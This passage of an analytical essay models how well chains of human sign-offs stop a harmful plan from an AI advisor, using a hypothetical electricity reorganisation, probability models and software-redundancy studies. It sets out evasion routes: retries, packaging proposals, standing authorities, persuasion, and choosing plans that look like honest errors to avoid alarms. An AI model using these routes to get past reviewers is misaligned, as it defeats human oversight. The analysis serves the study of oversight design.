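More care would not help reviewers much, because the reason to refuse isn't in the papers they have. Suppose one staff reduction in 500 is part of a dangerous plan and looks exactly like the other 499. The personnel office can stop the dangerous one only by refusing all 500, and no company would accept that. The office is therefore as likely to approve the dangerous one as any other. If each office approves 93 per cent of ordinary proposals, as estimated earlier from the company's records, that probability is 93 per cent.

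The experiment with greenhouse gas figures also supports this, although it tested a simpler task. Workers were good at noticing that two numbers did not match, but poor at noticing that a number broke a rule, which required connecting the table with information elsewhere on the screen. A reviewer who receives one part of a reorganisation has to make a harder connection, and some of the information she needs is in another department's file.

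The premise that each reviewer has a real chance of refusing is therefore much more plausible for reviewers who see the whole plan. In the electricity company, these might be the chief executive, the board and perhaps grid operations. The other sign-offs still protect against bad contracts and unlawful dismissals, but do little to prevent a danger that arises from how the parts of the plan combine.

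### Can an advisor talk a professional round?

Besides choosing among plans, the advisor can argue for the one it chooses. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This is stronger evidence than the five conversations in which Yudkowsky played a prisoner trying to persuade a gatekeeper to release him, and it counts against the view that AI can be only slightly more persuasive than a skilled human.

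It is less clear that the result applies to a finance director. A layperson who gives to a charity after hearing a good case for it has not neglected any duty and may be acting sensibly. A reviewer has documents to check the case against, colleagues to ask and a reputation to lose if the plan goes wrong. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about persuading people against their own interests could still be right despite the new result.

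But a professional duty to check doesn't guarantee much checking. Utah's judges have a constitutional duty to examine each application, yet one of them took 46 seconds to approve nearly 2,700 words of detailed argument for a no-knock search at night. The judge was reading a routine document, not the work of a brilliant persuader, and probably had a long queue. An AI advisor may find it easier to get a plan into such a queue than to win an argument about it.

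Legal training may make a reviewer somewhat more likely to refuse. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that the odds of approving an application were about 0.4 times as high for judges with law degrees as for judges without them, after allowing for differences such as district and time of day. If a judge without a law degree approved 98 per cent of applications, a similar judge with one would approve about 95 per cent. However, only about 7 per cent of the judges lacked a law degree, and the researchers warn against reading their results as cause and effect.

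People sometimes refuse under pressure, so we can't assume that a capable advisor will get whatever it asks for. In test runs that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which changes go into the software, rejected malicious code despite pressure to accept it. The strictest judges in Utah turned down more than one application in five, though not necessarily the bad ones.

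For the electricity company, one or two careful reviewers may matter more than all the others. In the earlier case, only engineering and grid operations notice the danger, and the other eight reviewers treat the reorganisation as routine. If those two each refuse the plan half the time, it has about a 14 per cent chance of passing. If they refuse it 73 per cent of the time, as often as the unaided law students refused seriously defective cases, that chance falls to about 4 per cent. Without the two careful reviewers, the plan would pass about 56 per cent of the time, and replacing them with eight more routine reviewers would only lower that to about 31 per cent.

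Managers who want to know whether they have such reviewers could do what Anthropic did and slip in test proposals they know are bad, with a safeguard so that nobody carries them out. Even five tests would help, because a reviewer who approves half of all bad proposals would approve all five only about 3 per cent of the time, while one who approves 93 per cent of them would do so about 70 per cent of the time. The tests would need to be as convincing as possible, because a reviewer who catches the average bad plan may still approve the one an advisor would choose for her.

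## Steps that can be retried, merged or avoided

Even a reviewer who refuses most bad plans gives little protection if the advisor can keep asking her, or if someone can carry out the plan without her approval. The first two premises of the argument from many approvals exclude both possibilities by requiring every sign-off and allowing only one try at each.

Elinor Bowen questioned similar assumptions in her 1982 reply to the Oakland study. Besides the product rule, she used conditional probabilities and the rule for the chance that at least one of several events happens, and reached a much more optimistic view of government programmes. Her version allowed for four tactics: persistence, packaging several clearances together, reducing the policy, and engineering a bandwagon, in which early approvals make later ones more likely. A bandwagon works by making reviewers less independent, while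 the other three change how many approvals a plan needs or how many chances it gets.

Bowen was advising people who wanted public programmes to succeed. Her tactics would be just as useful to an AI advisor with a harmful plan, or to a manager who likes the plan and hasn't noticed the harm.

### Asking again

Suppose the electricity company allows three tries at each of the ten sign-offs, and each try has an independent 0.5 chance of success. A reviewer now stops the reorganisation only if she refuses it three times, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 0.125. The plan therefore gets past her with probability 0.875, and past all ten reviewers with probability 0.875¹⁰, or about 0.26. In general, with *k* tries at each of *n* sign-offs,

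P(plan passes) = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)ⁿ.

Two extra tries at each step raise the plan's chance of success from one in a thousand to about one in four, and a third raises it above one half.

This calculation assumes that a refused plan keeps the approvals it already has. If every refusal cancels them and sends the plan back to the first reviewer, the plan gets three attempts at the whole chain, and its total chance of approval is about 0.3 per cent. A company can therefore get far more protection from the same ten people by making revised plans start again, although this would also slow down good plans.

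The figure of 0.26 is also too high because a refusal is evidence about the reviewer. Suppose each reviewer is equally likely to be sympathetic or opposed to the plan, and that a sympathetic reviewer approves it with probability 0.9 on each try and an opposed one with probability 0.1. The first try still succeeds half the time. But a reviewer who has refused once is nine times as likely to be opposed as sympathetic, so a second try succeeds only 18 per cent of the time, and a third only 11 per cent. Three tries get the plan past one such reviewer 63.5 per cent of the time and past ten of them about 1 per cent of the time, which is still about ten times the advisor's chance with a single try at each.

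Real review systems fall somewhere between these two cases. The approval rates for Utah's warrants imply that officers who were refused a warrant eventually got it roughly seven times in ten. The US Food and Drug Administration runs a programme to register HIV drugs for use in poorer countries. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* reports that 95 of 260 applications, or 37 per cent, received at least one letter refusing approval and listing deficiencies. If later submissions had also had a 37 per cent chance of refusal, about 35 applications would have received a second letter and about 13 a third. The actual numbers were 42 and 20. The true difference in success between first and later tries may be larger, because applicants who gave up after one letter could not receive another.

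Many applicants still succeeded by resubmitting. *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines* followed documents that a World Health Organization committee did not fully approve at first submission between 2014 and 2017. By January 2018, the committee had approved 24 of the 28 final guidelines it had first turned down outright, after a median of 2.5 submissions. It had also approved seven of the 15 rejected proposals for new guidelines. Of the 19 documents still without full approval, some of which had conditional approval, 14 had never been resubmitted. In Zimbabwe, *A Retrospective Analysis of Applications for Registration of Generic Medicines* found that approved applications had gone through a median of three review cycles, against two for refused ones. Some of the refused applicants may have stopped trying.

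These applicants could usually learn what was wrong and correct it, which is what a review is for. If the advisor's revisions remove the danger from the reorganisation, the reviewers have done their job even though they eventually approve it. But when a reviewer explains a refusal, the advisor also learns what the reviewer noticed. If engineering objects to dismissing the crews who operate substations by hand, the advisor could propose a contractor who promises to supply crews in an emergency. The new plan appears to answer the objection, but engineering now has to find out whether the contractor's crews exist and how long they would take to arrive.

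### Putting several approvals together

The company might also merge its ten approvals into three, perhaps because the managers think the process is too slow. If each of the three has a 0.5 chance of being granted, the plan passes with probability 0.5³, or 0.125, which is 128 times its original chance.

Merging helps the advisor this much only if a panel is as easy to convince as one person. If ten reviewers sit on three panels and every member must still agree, the company holds fewer meetings but the plan is as hard to pass as before. If each panel decides by majority, a single reviewer can no longer block the plan. Suppose engineering, grid operations and security form one panel. Engineering and grid operations each approve the reorganisation with probability 0.5, while security treats it as routine and approves with probability 0.93. All three approve about 23 per cent of the time when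 they act separately, but a panel that needs only two of their three votes approves about 72 per cent of the time.

On the other hand, a merged review can catch harmful plans whose parts look harmless separately. The reorganisation would pass 48 per cent of the time if ten departments each saw only their own part and approved with probability 0.93, but only 12.5 per cent of the time if three panels each saw the whole plan and approved with probability 0.5. So the risk of merging approvals depends on whether the people who can recognise the danger see more of the plan, and whether they can still refuse it.

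Proposals can be packaged together, as well as approvals. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, observed that a policy's chance of adoption depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. He examined ten pieces of environmental legislation to see how devices such as coupling a measure with other legislation could spread the benefits and costs. The electricity company's advisor could do the same by combining the reorganisation with new equipment that engineering has wanted for years. Engineering would then have a reason to approve the proposal even if its opinion of the reorganisation had not changed, because refusing would mean losing the equipment.

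### Other plans and smaller plans

The first premise is about a single plan, but the advisor may have many. Suppose it can think of 1,000 ways to leave the region unable to restore power, and each has an independent 0.001 chance of getting every approval it needs. The chance that they all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance that at least one passes is about 0.63.

This figure is much too high for a single company, because the same reviewers judge all the plans. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that these reviewers would refuse every plan of this kind, and a 1 per cent chance that they are careless enough to approve one in ten. Each plan's overall chance of approval is still 0.001. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 plans is approved is only about 1 per cent, because none can be approved unless the reviewers are careless.

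The figure is more realistic if the same advisor works for 1,000 electricity companies and proposes one plan to each. The companies employ different reviewers, so their decisions may be closer to independent. Each company could correctly believe it is very unlikely to approve a harmful plan, but a regulator responsible for all 1,000 should expect about one such approval.

The advisor can also scale back the plan, as Bowen's implementers might scale back a policy. If each approval has a probability of 0.5, every sign-off that a smaller plan avoids doubles its chance of passing. If the advisor dropped the dismissals, the personnel and legal departments might no longer need to approve, and the plan would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of passing the remaining eight sign-offs.

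Dropping the dismissals would also remove the danger, because the region could still restore power by hand. The approval chain would then have protected the region without anyone refusing approval. But the advisor might find an easier way to eliminate the crews. If the company stops replacing retirees, the crews will disappear over several years, and that decision may need only one manager's consent. The ten sign-offs protect the region only if they cover every practical way of causing the harm, including inaction.

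### One approval that covers many decisions

A standing authority is an approval given in advance for a class of later decisions. It may reduce the number of sign-offs more than retrying or merging steps would, because the later decisions no longer go to the original reviewers.

American surveillance law gives an idea of the scale. To spy on someone inside the United States, or on an American abroad, the government generally needs an order from a special court for that target. For foreigners abroad, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act instead let the court approve categories of intelligence and procedures for choosing targets, for up to a year at a time. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the court issued 278 individual orders in 2025, covering an estimated 606 targets. It issued only three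 Section 702 orders that year, while surveillance under Section 702 covered an estimated 349,823 targets.

The two systems cover different people under different legal tests, so these figures don't show how many of the foreign targets a judge would have refused. Section 702 also has other checks. Officials must write down the facts that justify each target, the Justice Department reviews the National Security Agency's targeting decisions, and the court can limit or end the authority if it is dissatisfied with how agencies have used it. But a later review protects people differently from a required sign-off, because surveillance under a standing authority continues until somebody objects instead of waiting for somebody to agree.

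A standing authority can outlast the law that created it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but approvals already in force remain valid until they run out. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the court gave a one-year approval in March. When it ends, the government will generally need a separate order for each target unless Congress passes a new law. The same surveillance can therefore require many more approvals. In Oakland, by contrast, the participants had to keep agreeing, which gave each of them repeated chances to stop the project.

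In February 2025 the court refused a request to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, but it approved one seven weeks later. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reported that, after the law expired, more than two dozen advocacy groups asked congressional leaders not to put a renewal into the annual defence bill or other must-pass legislation. They wanted lawmakers to debate the renewal separately, without the kind of coupling that Zeckhauser described.

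An electricity company could create a standing authority almost by accident. Suppose the advisor drafts a software contract with a clause letting the chief executive make "any changes to sites and staffing needed to achieve the savings". If all ten reviewers treat the contract as routine, it has a 48 per cent chance of passing. The reorganisation then needs only the chief executive's approval, so the chance of it clearing both steps is about 24 per cent. If she refuses the first version, the advisor can bring her others without going back to engineering. The protection from requiring ten sign-offs for a reorganisation therefore depends on the rules for delegating the power to approve one.

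### What a refusal can set off

The discussion so far has treated each refusal as only one failed attempt for the advisor. Defenders of the argument can reply that the person who refuses may also alert others. A grid engineer who sees that the plan would leave the region without power may warn the board and the regulator, and ask what else the advisor has recommended. That could end both the reorganisation and the advisor's credibility.

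If *h* is the chance of an alarm at each step, and alarms are independent, the chance of getting through *n* steps without one is

P(no alarm) = (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

For *h* = 0.1 and ten steps, this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If an advisor's plan needed no approvals but had to be shown to ten people, it would still cause an alarm about two times in three.

Alarms matter most to an advisor that keeps trying. Suppose that each time a reviewer sees the reorganisation, she approves it with probability 0.5, refuses quietly with probability 0.5 − *h*, and raises an alarm that ends everything with probability *h*. With unlimited tries, quiet refusals only cause delay, so she eventually either approves or raises the alarm. The chance that she approves first is

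*p* / (*p* + *h*).

For *p* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.1, this is about 0.83 for one reviewer and 0.16 for ten. The table compares the plan's chance of passing all ten sign-offs under different rules.

| Tries allowed at each sign-off | No alarms | Alarm chance of 0.01 per try | Alarm chance of 0.1 per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Three | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 82% | 16% |

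The effect is even greater for an advisor with many alternative plans. With an alarm chance of 0.1 and one try per sign-off, an advisor that submits one plan after another will get one through before the first alarm about one time in 200. Without alarms, it would be certain to succeed eventually. So if refusals often lead to alarms, persistence and alternative plans may help the advisor much less than Bowen's tactics suggest.

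The figure of 0.1 is a guess, with no better empirical basis than the Oakland probabilities that Alexander criticised. It may be too high for routine reviews. More than a third of the applications in the HIV drug programme met at least one refusal, and many of those applicants tried again. To raise an alarm, a reviewer has to think that a proposal is worse than inadequate, but a dangerous recommendation from an AI advisor will often look like an ordinary mistake. The table shows that if only one try in 100 causes an alarm, alarms hardly reduce the plan's chances.

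The threat of an alarm may also affect which plan the advisor proposes. An advisor that wants to remain trusted has a reason to avoid plans that would shock people and to choose ones that would look like honest errors if anyone objected. An advisor without long-term aims lacks this incentive, so it is easier to catch.

Delay also helps the defenders' case. Most of the WHO documents won approval within a month or two of the first submission, but one of the final guidelines that the committee first turned down took 13 months. During a long review, a storm could show why the electricity company needs its substation crews, or a new head of grid operations could ask about them. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that such an event exposes the danger, a plan that takes ten months has about a 60 per cent chance of staying unexposed, and one that takes 30 months has about a 21 per cent chance.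 The advisor's retries therefore make exposure more likely by prolonging the review, even when every refusal is quiet. But this protection disappears if the reviewers decide quickly, or if a standing authority lets the chief executive act at once.

The calculation for alarms depends on independence just as much as the calculation for approvals does. Suppose that in nine companies out of ten, everyone trusts the advisor and no reviewer would raise an alarm, while in the tenth every reviewer would. The average chance of an alarm at each step is still 0.1, but a plan that goes to ten reviewers now avoids an alarm 90 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent under the formula, which assumes independence.

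## Correlated reviewers and how fast the limit weakens

If ten reviewers each approve the electricity company's harmful reorganisation with probability 0.5, the product rule gives it a one in 1,024 chance of passing them all. The exact formula, the chain rule, uses each later reviewer's probability of approving given that all earlier reviewers have approved. The board decides last, so the formula uses how often it approves proposals that nine others have accepted, rather than how often it approves proposals in general.

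These two rates can be very different even if the board never learns what the others decided, because the board reads the same plan, and a plan that has convinced nine people is probably convincing. If the first reviewer approves with probability 0.5 and each later one with a conditional probability of 0.8, the reorganisation passes about 7 per cent of the time, nearly 70 times as often as the product rule implies.

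### The multiple-stage fallacy

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the fallacy that came up with the Oakland figures. Yudkowsky blames the mistake on three habits. People multiply ordinary probabilities where they need conditional ones, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when a stage is nearly certain. The argument about AI advisors is open to all three criticisms. An advisor may have other routes, such as the contract clause that reduced ten sign-offs to one, and the guess of 0.5 is as far as possible from both 0 and 1.

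His example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast for Donald Trump's first presidential run. Silver counted six stages to the Republican nomination and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each, or about 2 per cent overall, according to van Gelder (2016) in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75 per cent, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*.

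Silver's low initial estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable, since the result surprised many people. His likelier mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have at most an even chance at each of the others. Passing them was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. It also changed the contest. According to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to favour him. Early approvals are likewise evidence of a plan's appeal, and they can also help it if later reviewers hear about them.

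Multiplication is still valid. By the chain rule, it gives the right answer for any number of stages if each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier stages. Many good forecasters break questions into conditional steps, partly because people tend to overestimate the chance of a dramatic event after hearing one piece of news that hints at it. Van Gelder connects Yudkowsky's point with the opposite mistake, in which people allegedly fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events. Perhaps people keep doing this because few chains of events in ordinary life are independent.

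Conditional probabilities are hard to estimate in practice. To estimate the board's conditional probability of approval, a manager has to imagine that nine colleagues have approved a plan to dismiss the only crews who can restore power by hand, and ask what sort of plan or company would produce those approvals. If she finds the scenario absurd, she will be tempted to keep the original 0.5, but nine such approvals would be a good reason to change her mind about her colleagues.

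Small errors also build up. If ten stages each have a true conditional probability of 0.9 and a cautious forecaster puts each at 0.8, she gets 11 per cent for the whole chain instead of 35. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite danger, overestimating an outcome's probability when combining many alternative routes to it. For example, treating an advisor's 1,000 harmful plans for a single company as independent made success look far too likely. So correlation can make the product rule understate the chance that a harmful plan passes an approval chain and overstate the chance that at least one of an advisor's many plans succeeds.

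### Plans with different appeal

A simple model shows how large the error for an approval chain can be. Each plan has an appeal, *t*, which is the probability that any one reviewer of this kind would approve it. The appeal varies from plan to plan, but once it is fixed, reviewers decide independently, because anything else that affects them, such as a busy week, is particular to each person.

A plan with appeal *t* gets all *n* approvals with probability *t*ⁿ. Averaging over the plans that might come up gives

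P(all *n* approve) = average of *t*ⁿ.

The product rule works in the other order. It takes the average appeal first and then raises it to the power *n*.

The order of averaging and multiplying makes a big difference. If half of all plans have an appeal of 0.9 and half 0.1, the average is 0.5. Two reviewers both approve 81 per cent of the appealing plans and 1 per cent of the others, or 41 per cent overall, compared with 25 per cent under the product rule. Ten reviewers all approve 35 per cent of the appealing plans and virtually none of the others, or about 17 per cent overall, compared with 0.1 per cent under the product rule.

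For two reviewers, the size of the error has an exact formula. Write *m* for the average appeal. The variance, a standard measure of how much the appeal varies, is the average of (*t* − *m*)². Multiplying out the square gives

variance = average of *t*² − 2*m* × *m* + *m*² = average of *t*² − *m*²,

and therefore

P(both approve) = *m*² + variance.

In the example, every plan is 0.4 away from the average, so the variance is 0.16 and the chance that both reviewers approve is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. A variance can't be negative, so in this model the product rule never overstates that chance. It is exact only if every plan has the same appeal.

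The same holds for longer chains. On a graph, *t*ⁿ curves upwards, so it never falls below the straight line that touches it at *m*:

*t*ⁿ ≥ *m*ⁿ + *n* × *m*ⁿ⁻¹ × (*t* − *m*).

The last term averages to zero over all plans, because the appeals above *m* balance those below it. So the average of *t*ⁿ is at least *m*ⁿ.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed this model at NASA to study programs that fail on the same inputs. They illustrate it with two coins that both land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If each condition is equally likely, both coins land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of 25. But ten such coins would all land tails about three times as often as the product rule implies, so a barely noticeable dependence between two reviewers can matter a great deal in a long chain.

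The reviewers' decisions in this model are correlated because some plans are more convincing than others, even though the reviewers never meet, copy each other or consult the same advisor.

### What ten sign-offs are worth

To calculate the chance of getting ten approvals, we need to know how the appeal varies. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape, and the model then gives

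P(all *n* approve) = *a*/(*a* + *b*) × (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*a* + *n* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *n* − 1).

The first factor is the average appeal, and the others are the conditional approval probabilities from the chain rule. The correlation between two reviewers is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), which in this model ranges from 0 for independent decisions to 1 for identical ones.

The uniform distribution, in which every appeal from 0 to 1 is equally likely, is the easiest case. It has *a* = *b* = 1, so the correlation is one third. The first reviewer approves half the time, the second approves two thirds of what the first approved, the third approves three quarters of what the first two approved, and so on up to ten elevenths for the tenth reviewer. When we multiply these fractions, each top cancels the bottom of the fraction before it:

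1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11.

A plan that the product rule gives one chance in 1,024 therefore has one chance in 11 under this model. The same model also differs from Silver's forecast, giving a candidate whose strength could be anything from 0 to 1 a one in seven chance of passing six stages. After he passes four, his chance of passing the other two is 5/6 × 6/7, or 71 per cent, close to the prediction markets' 75. The match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows how far a forecast can reasonably move after four successes.

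One way to express the damage is the effective number of sign-offs, which is how many independent reviewers would be as hard to pass as the correlated ones. If each reviewer's ordinary approval probability is *p*, then

effective number = log P(all approve) / log *p*.

For the uniform distribution this is log(1/11) / log(1/2), or about 3.5. The table gives results for different correlations when each reviewer approves half of all plans. The last column shows how many correlated reviewers the company would need to make a plan as unlikely to pass as it would be with ten independent ones.

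| Correlation | How often two reviewers agree | Chance of passing all ten | Effective number of sign-offs | Reviewers needed to match ten independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.038 | 4.7 | 76 |
| One third | 67% | 0.091 | 3.5 | 1,023 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.176 | 2.5 | About 334,000 |

Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.2 agree 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for independent reviewers. This small increase makes the harmful plan about 39 times as likely to get through. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers provide about as much protection as two or three independent ones.

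The last column grows so quickly because, when reviewers are correlated, the plan's chance of approval no longer falls exponentially as reviewers are added. Each added independent reviewer halves that chance, so going from ten to 20 reviewers reduces it from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. With a correlation of one third, the chance is 1/(*n* + 1), and the same increase only reduces it from one in 11 to one in 21. This slower decline is called a power law. For a long chain, doubling the number of reviewers cuts the chance to about a quarter if the correlation is 0.2, about half if it is one third, and about 70 per cent if it is 0.5.

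Extra reviewers add so little because the earlier ones have already stopped most of the plans that people tend to refuse. In the uniform case, the plans that survive ten reviews have an average appeal of 0.92, so an eleventh reviewer would refuse only one in 12 of them. If 5 per cent of all harmful plans are so attractive that nobody would refuse them, at least 5 per cent will pass, however many reviewers the company adds.

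The figures in the table depend on the Beta distribution as well as on the correlation. Suppose half of all plans have an appeal of about 0.72 and half about 0.28. The correlation is then 0.2, but only about 2 per cent of plans pass all ten sign-offs. Suppose instead that a tenth of all plans please everyone, a tenth please no one, and the rest have an appeal of 0.5. The correlation is again 0.2, but 10 per cent of plans pass. So a company that measured how often each pair of its reviewers agrees could still be wrong by a factor of five about the share of plans that pass all ten sign-offs. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together.

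Correlation weakens protection most where the product rule predicts the most protection. Ten reviewers who each approve with probability 0.93, as they might if they mistook the reorganisation for routine business, would all approve it 48 per cent of the time if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.2, this rises to 68 per cent in the Beta model. The increase is modest because ten such reviewers offer little protection even when they are independent.

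An advisor that chooses among plans can weaken the limit further. The head of engineering would approve the five harmful reorganisations with probabilities from 0.05 to 0.80. If the other reviewers have the same approval probability as her for each plan, the advisor doesn't need a compromise and can propose her favourite, which all ten would approve 11 per cent of the time. If the advisor picked one of the five at random, all ten would approve it 2 per cent of the time. Applying the product rule to the average approval probability of 0.3 gives six in a million.

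Correlation also reduces how much managers can learn from a full set of signatures. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that passing a check multiplies the odds that a piece of work is correct by a fixed ratio: the chance that the check accepts correct work divided by the chance that it accepts incorrect work. Suppose one reorganisation in 100 is harmful, and each reviewer approves a safe one with probability 0.93 and a harmful one with probability 0.5. Each approval then multiplies the odds of safety by 1.86. Ten independent approvals multiply them by nearly 500, so only about one approved reorganisation in 50,000 would be harmful.

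If the appeal of the harmful plans instead follows the uniform distribution and nothing else changes, ten approvals multiply the odds by only about five, and about one approved reorganisation in 530 is harmful. The managers would see the same ten signatures in both cases and might feel equally safe.

### The strictest reviewer

Requiring every reviewer's approval gives some protection however correlated the reviewers are, because plans can't pass more often than the strictest reviewer approves them. If she approves 20 of 100 harmful plans, at most 20 can pass.

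There is also a lower limit. If ten reviewers each refuse five plans in 100, they can refuse at most 50 different plans between them, so at least 50 must pass. Aksu proves both limits for work that is correct only if every stage is correct, and the mathematics is the same for approvals:

1 − (sum of the refusal probabilities) ≤ P(all approve) ≤ smallest approval probability.

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is simply zero.

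If ten reviewers each approve with probability 0.5, the chance of passing can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The product rule gives 0.001, near the bottom of this range. For lenient reviewers who each approve with probability 0.95, the range is narrower, from 0.5 to 0.95, and the product rule gives 0.60.

A chain with one strict reviewer is less vulnerable to correlation. Suppose nine reviewers each approve the harmful plan with probability 0.9 and the tenth with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, the plan passes 7.7 per cent of the time, almost 80 times as often as it would with ten independent reviewers at 0.5. But correlation can raise that figure to at most 20 per cent, while with the ten reviewers at 0.5 it can raise the figure from 0.1 per cent to 50. A manager who doesn't know how her reviewers' decisions are related would therefore have a firmer guarantee with the one strict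 reviewer.

The whole chain also can't approve more plans than any group of its members would jointly approve. If engineering and grid operations would both approve only one harmful plan in ten, the reorganisation has at most a 10 per cent chance of approval, even if each alone would approve half of such plans. The managers can therefore find a useful limit by studying two reviewers closely, without working out how all ten are related.

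The limit protects the company only if the strict reviewer is also strict about the plan the advisor chooses for her, and nobody can overrule or bypass her.

### When reviewers become warier

Dependence can also help the company, as when a board grows suspicious of easy agreement. Suppose the nine other reviewers are independent and the board approves half of all large proposals, but only a fifth of those that nobody has questioned. The reorganisation's chance of approval then falls from one in 1,024 to one in 2,560. The chance would be much lower if every reviewer reacted this way. If the conditional approval probabilities started at 0.5 and fell by 0.05 at each step, the tenth reviewer would approve only 5 per cent of the plans that reached her, and all ten would approve about one plan in 2.8 million.

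Reviewers don't have to know each other's decisions for this to happen. They may simply want different things. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams write by different methods. Applied to two reviewers, A and B, to whom the same plan may appeal differently, it gives

P(both approve) = *m*ᴬ × *m*ᴮ + covariance.

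Here *m*ᴬ and *m*ᴮ are the plans' average appeal to each reviewer. The covariance is positive if plans that appeal to one reviewer tend to appeal to the other, and negative if they tend not to.

For example, half of all plans might spend heavily on crews and equipment, and the other half might cut them. Engineering approves the first kind with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and finance does the reverse. Each department approves half of all plans, but both approve a given plan only 16 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.2), compared with 25 per cent under the product rule.

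This kind of opposition is hard to extend to a long chain. If procurement disagrees with engineering, and engineering disagrees with finance, procurement and finance will often agree. For ten reviewers, the average correlation between pairs can't be lower than −1/9, but it can be as high as 1. Reviewers with an average correlation of −1/9 can still block every plan, including the good ones, if exactly five of them approve each proposal.

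Whether wariness or shared enthusiasm is more common is an empirical question, so defenders of the argument cannot assume from the mathematics alone that the errors cancel out.

### Programs that failed together

In the 1980s, engineers tested a premise very similar to premise 4. Software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants had to be far more reliable than any one team could guarantee. One solution was N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs for the same task and the system compares their outputs. On one Swedish railway system, signals turned red if two programs disagreed, so either program could stop a train, much as any reviewer can stop a plan.

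Adding versions of a program is a good way to increase reliability if the versions fail independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains the theory with a reactor protected by two programs, either of which can shut it down. The danger is that both miss the same emergency. In the approval chain, a harmful plan corresponds to an emergency, and a reviewer who approves it corresponds to a program that misses the emergency. Some emergencies are harder to recognise than others, just as some harmful plans are more appealing.

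They work through a small invented case with five possible situations and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58 per cent of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail about three times in 100,000. In the example, both fail 0.37 per cent of the time, about 110 times as often, because nearly all the failures occur in two rare but difficult situations. When one program fails, the other also fails 64 per cent of the time.

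Eckhardt and Lee had already calculated how many more programs such dependence could require. In one case they assumed that nearly 99 per cent of inputs caused no failures, that the hardest input caused a tenth of programs to fail, and that an average program failed on about two inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would reduce the chance of failure to below one in a billion. In their model, reaching that level took 17 programs. They chose the numbers for illustration, since nobody had measured how difficulty varied across inputs.

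The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to each write a program for the same simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

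Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million further random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested several million times. Six of the 27 never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

But they often failed together. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same case about 130 times in the million. It happened 1,255 times. Knight and Leveson calculated that this was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

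The gap was even wider for larger groups. Independence predicts less than one case in which three or more programs fail together, but there were 704, including two in which eight failed at once. In the approval model, too, a dependence that looks moderate with two reviewers has a very large effect with ten.

Programs written far apart still failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Californian program failed on every one of those occasions too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

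The faults came from ordinary misunderstandings. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. More than one overlooked an order in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the task were hardest.

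Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. The study was clearly limited, since most of the students had less than a year of professional experience and the programs were short. But the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications, and did not conclude that using several programs was useless.

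Littlewood and colleagues point out that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios were worse than some individual programs. Correlated reviewers may likewise be much more reliable together than one reviewer, though much less reliable than the product rule implies.

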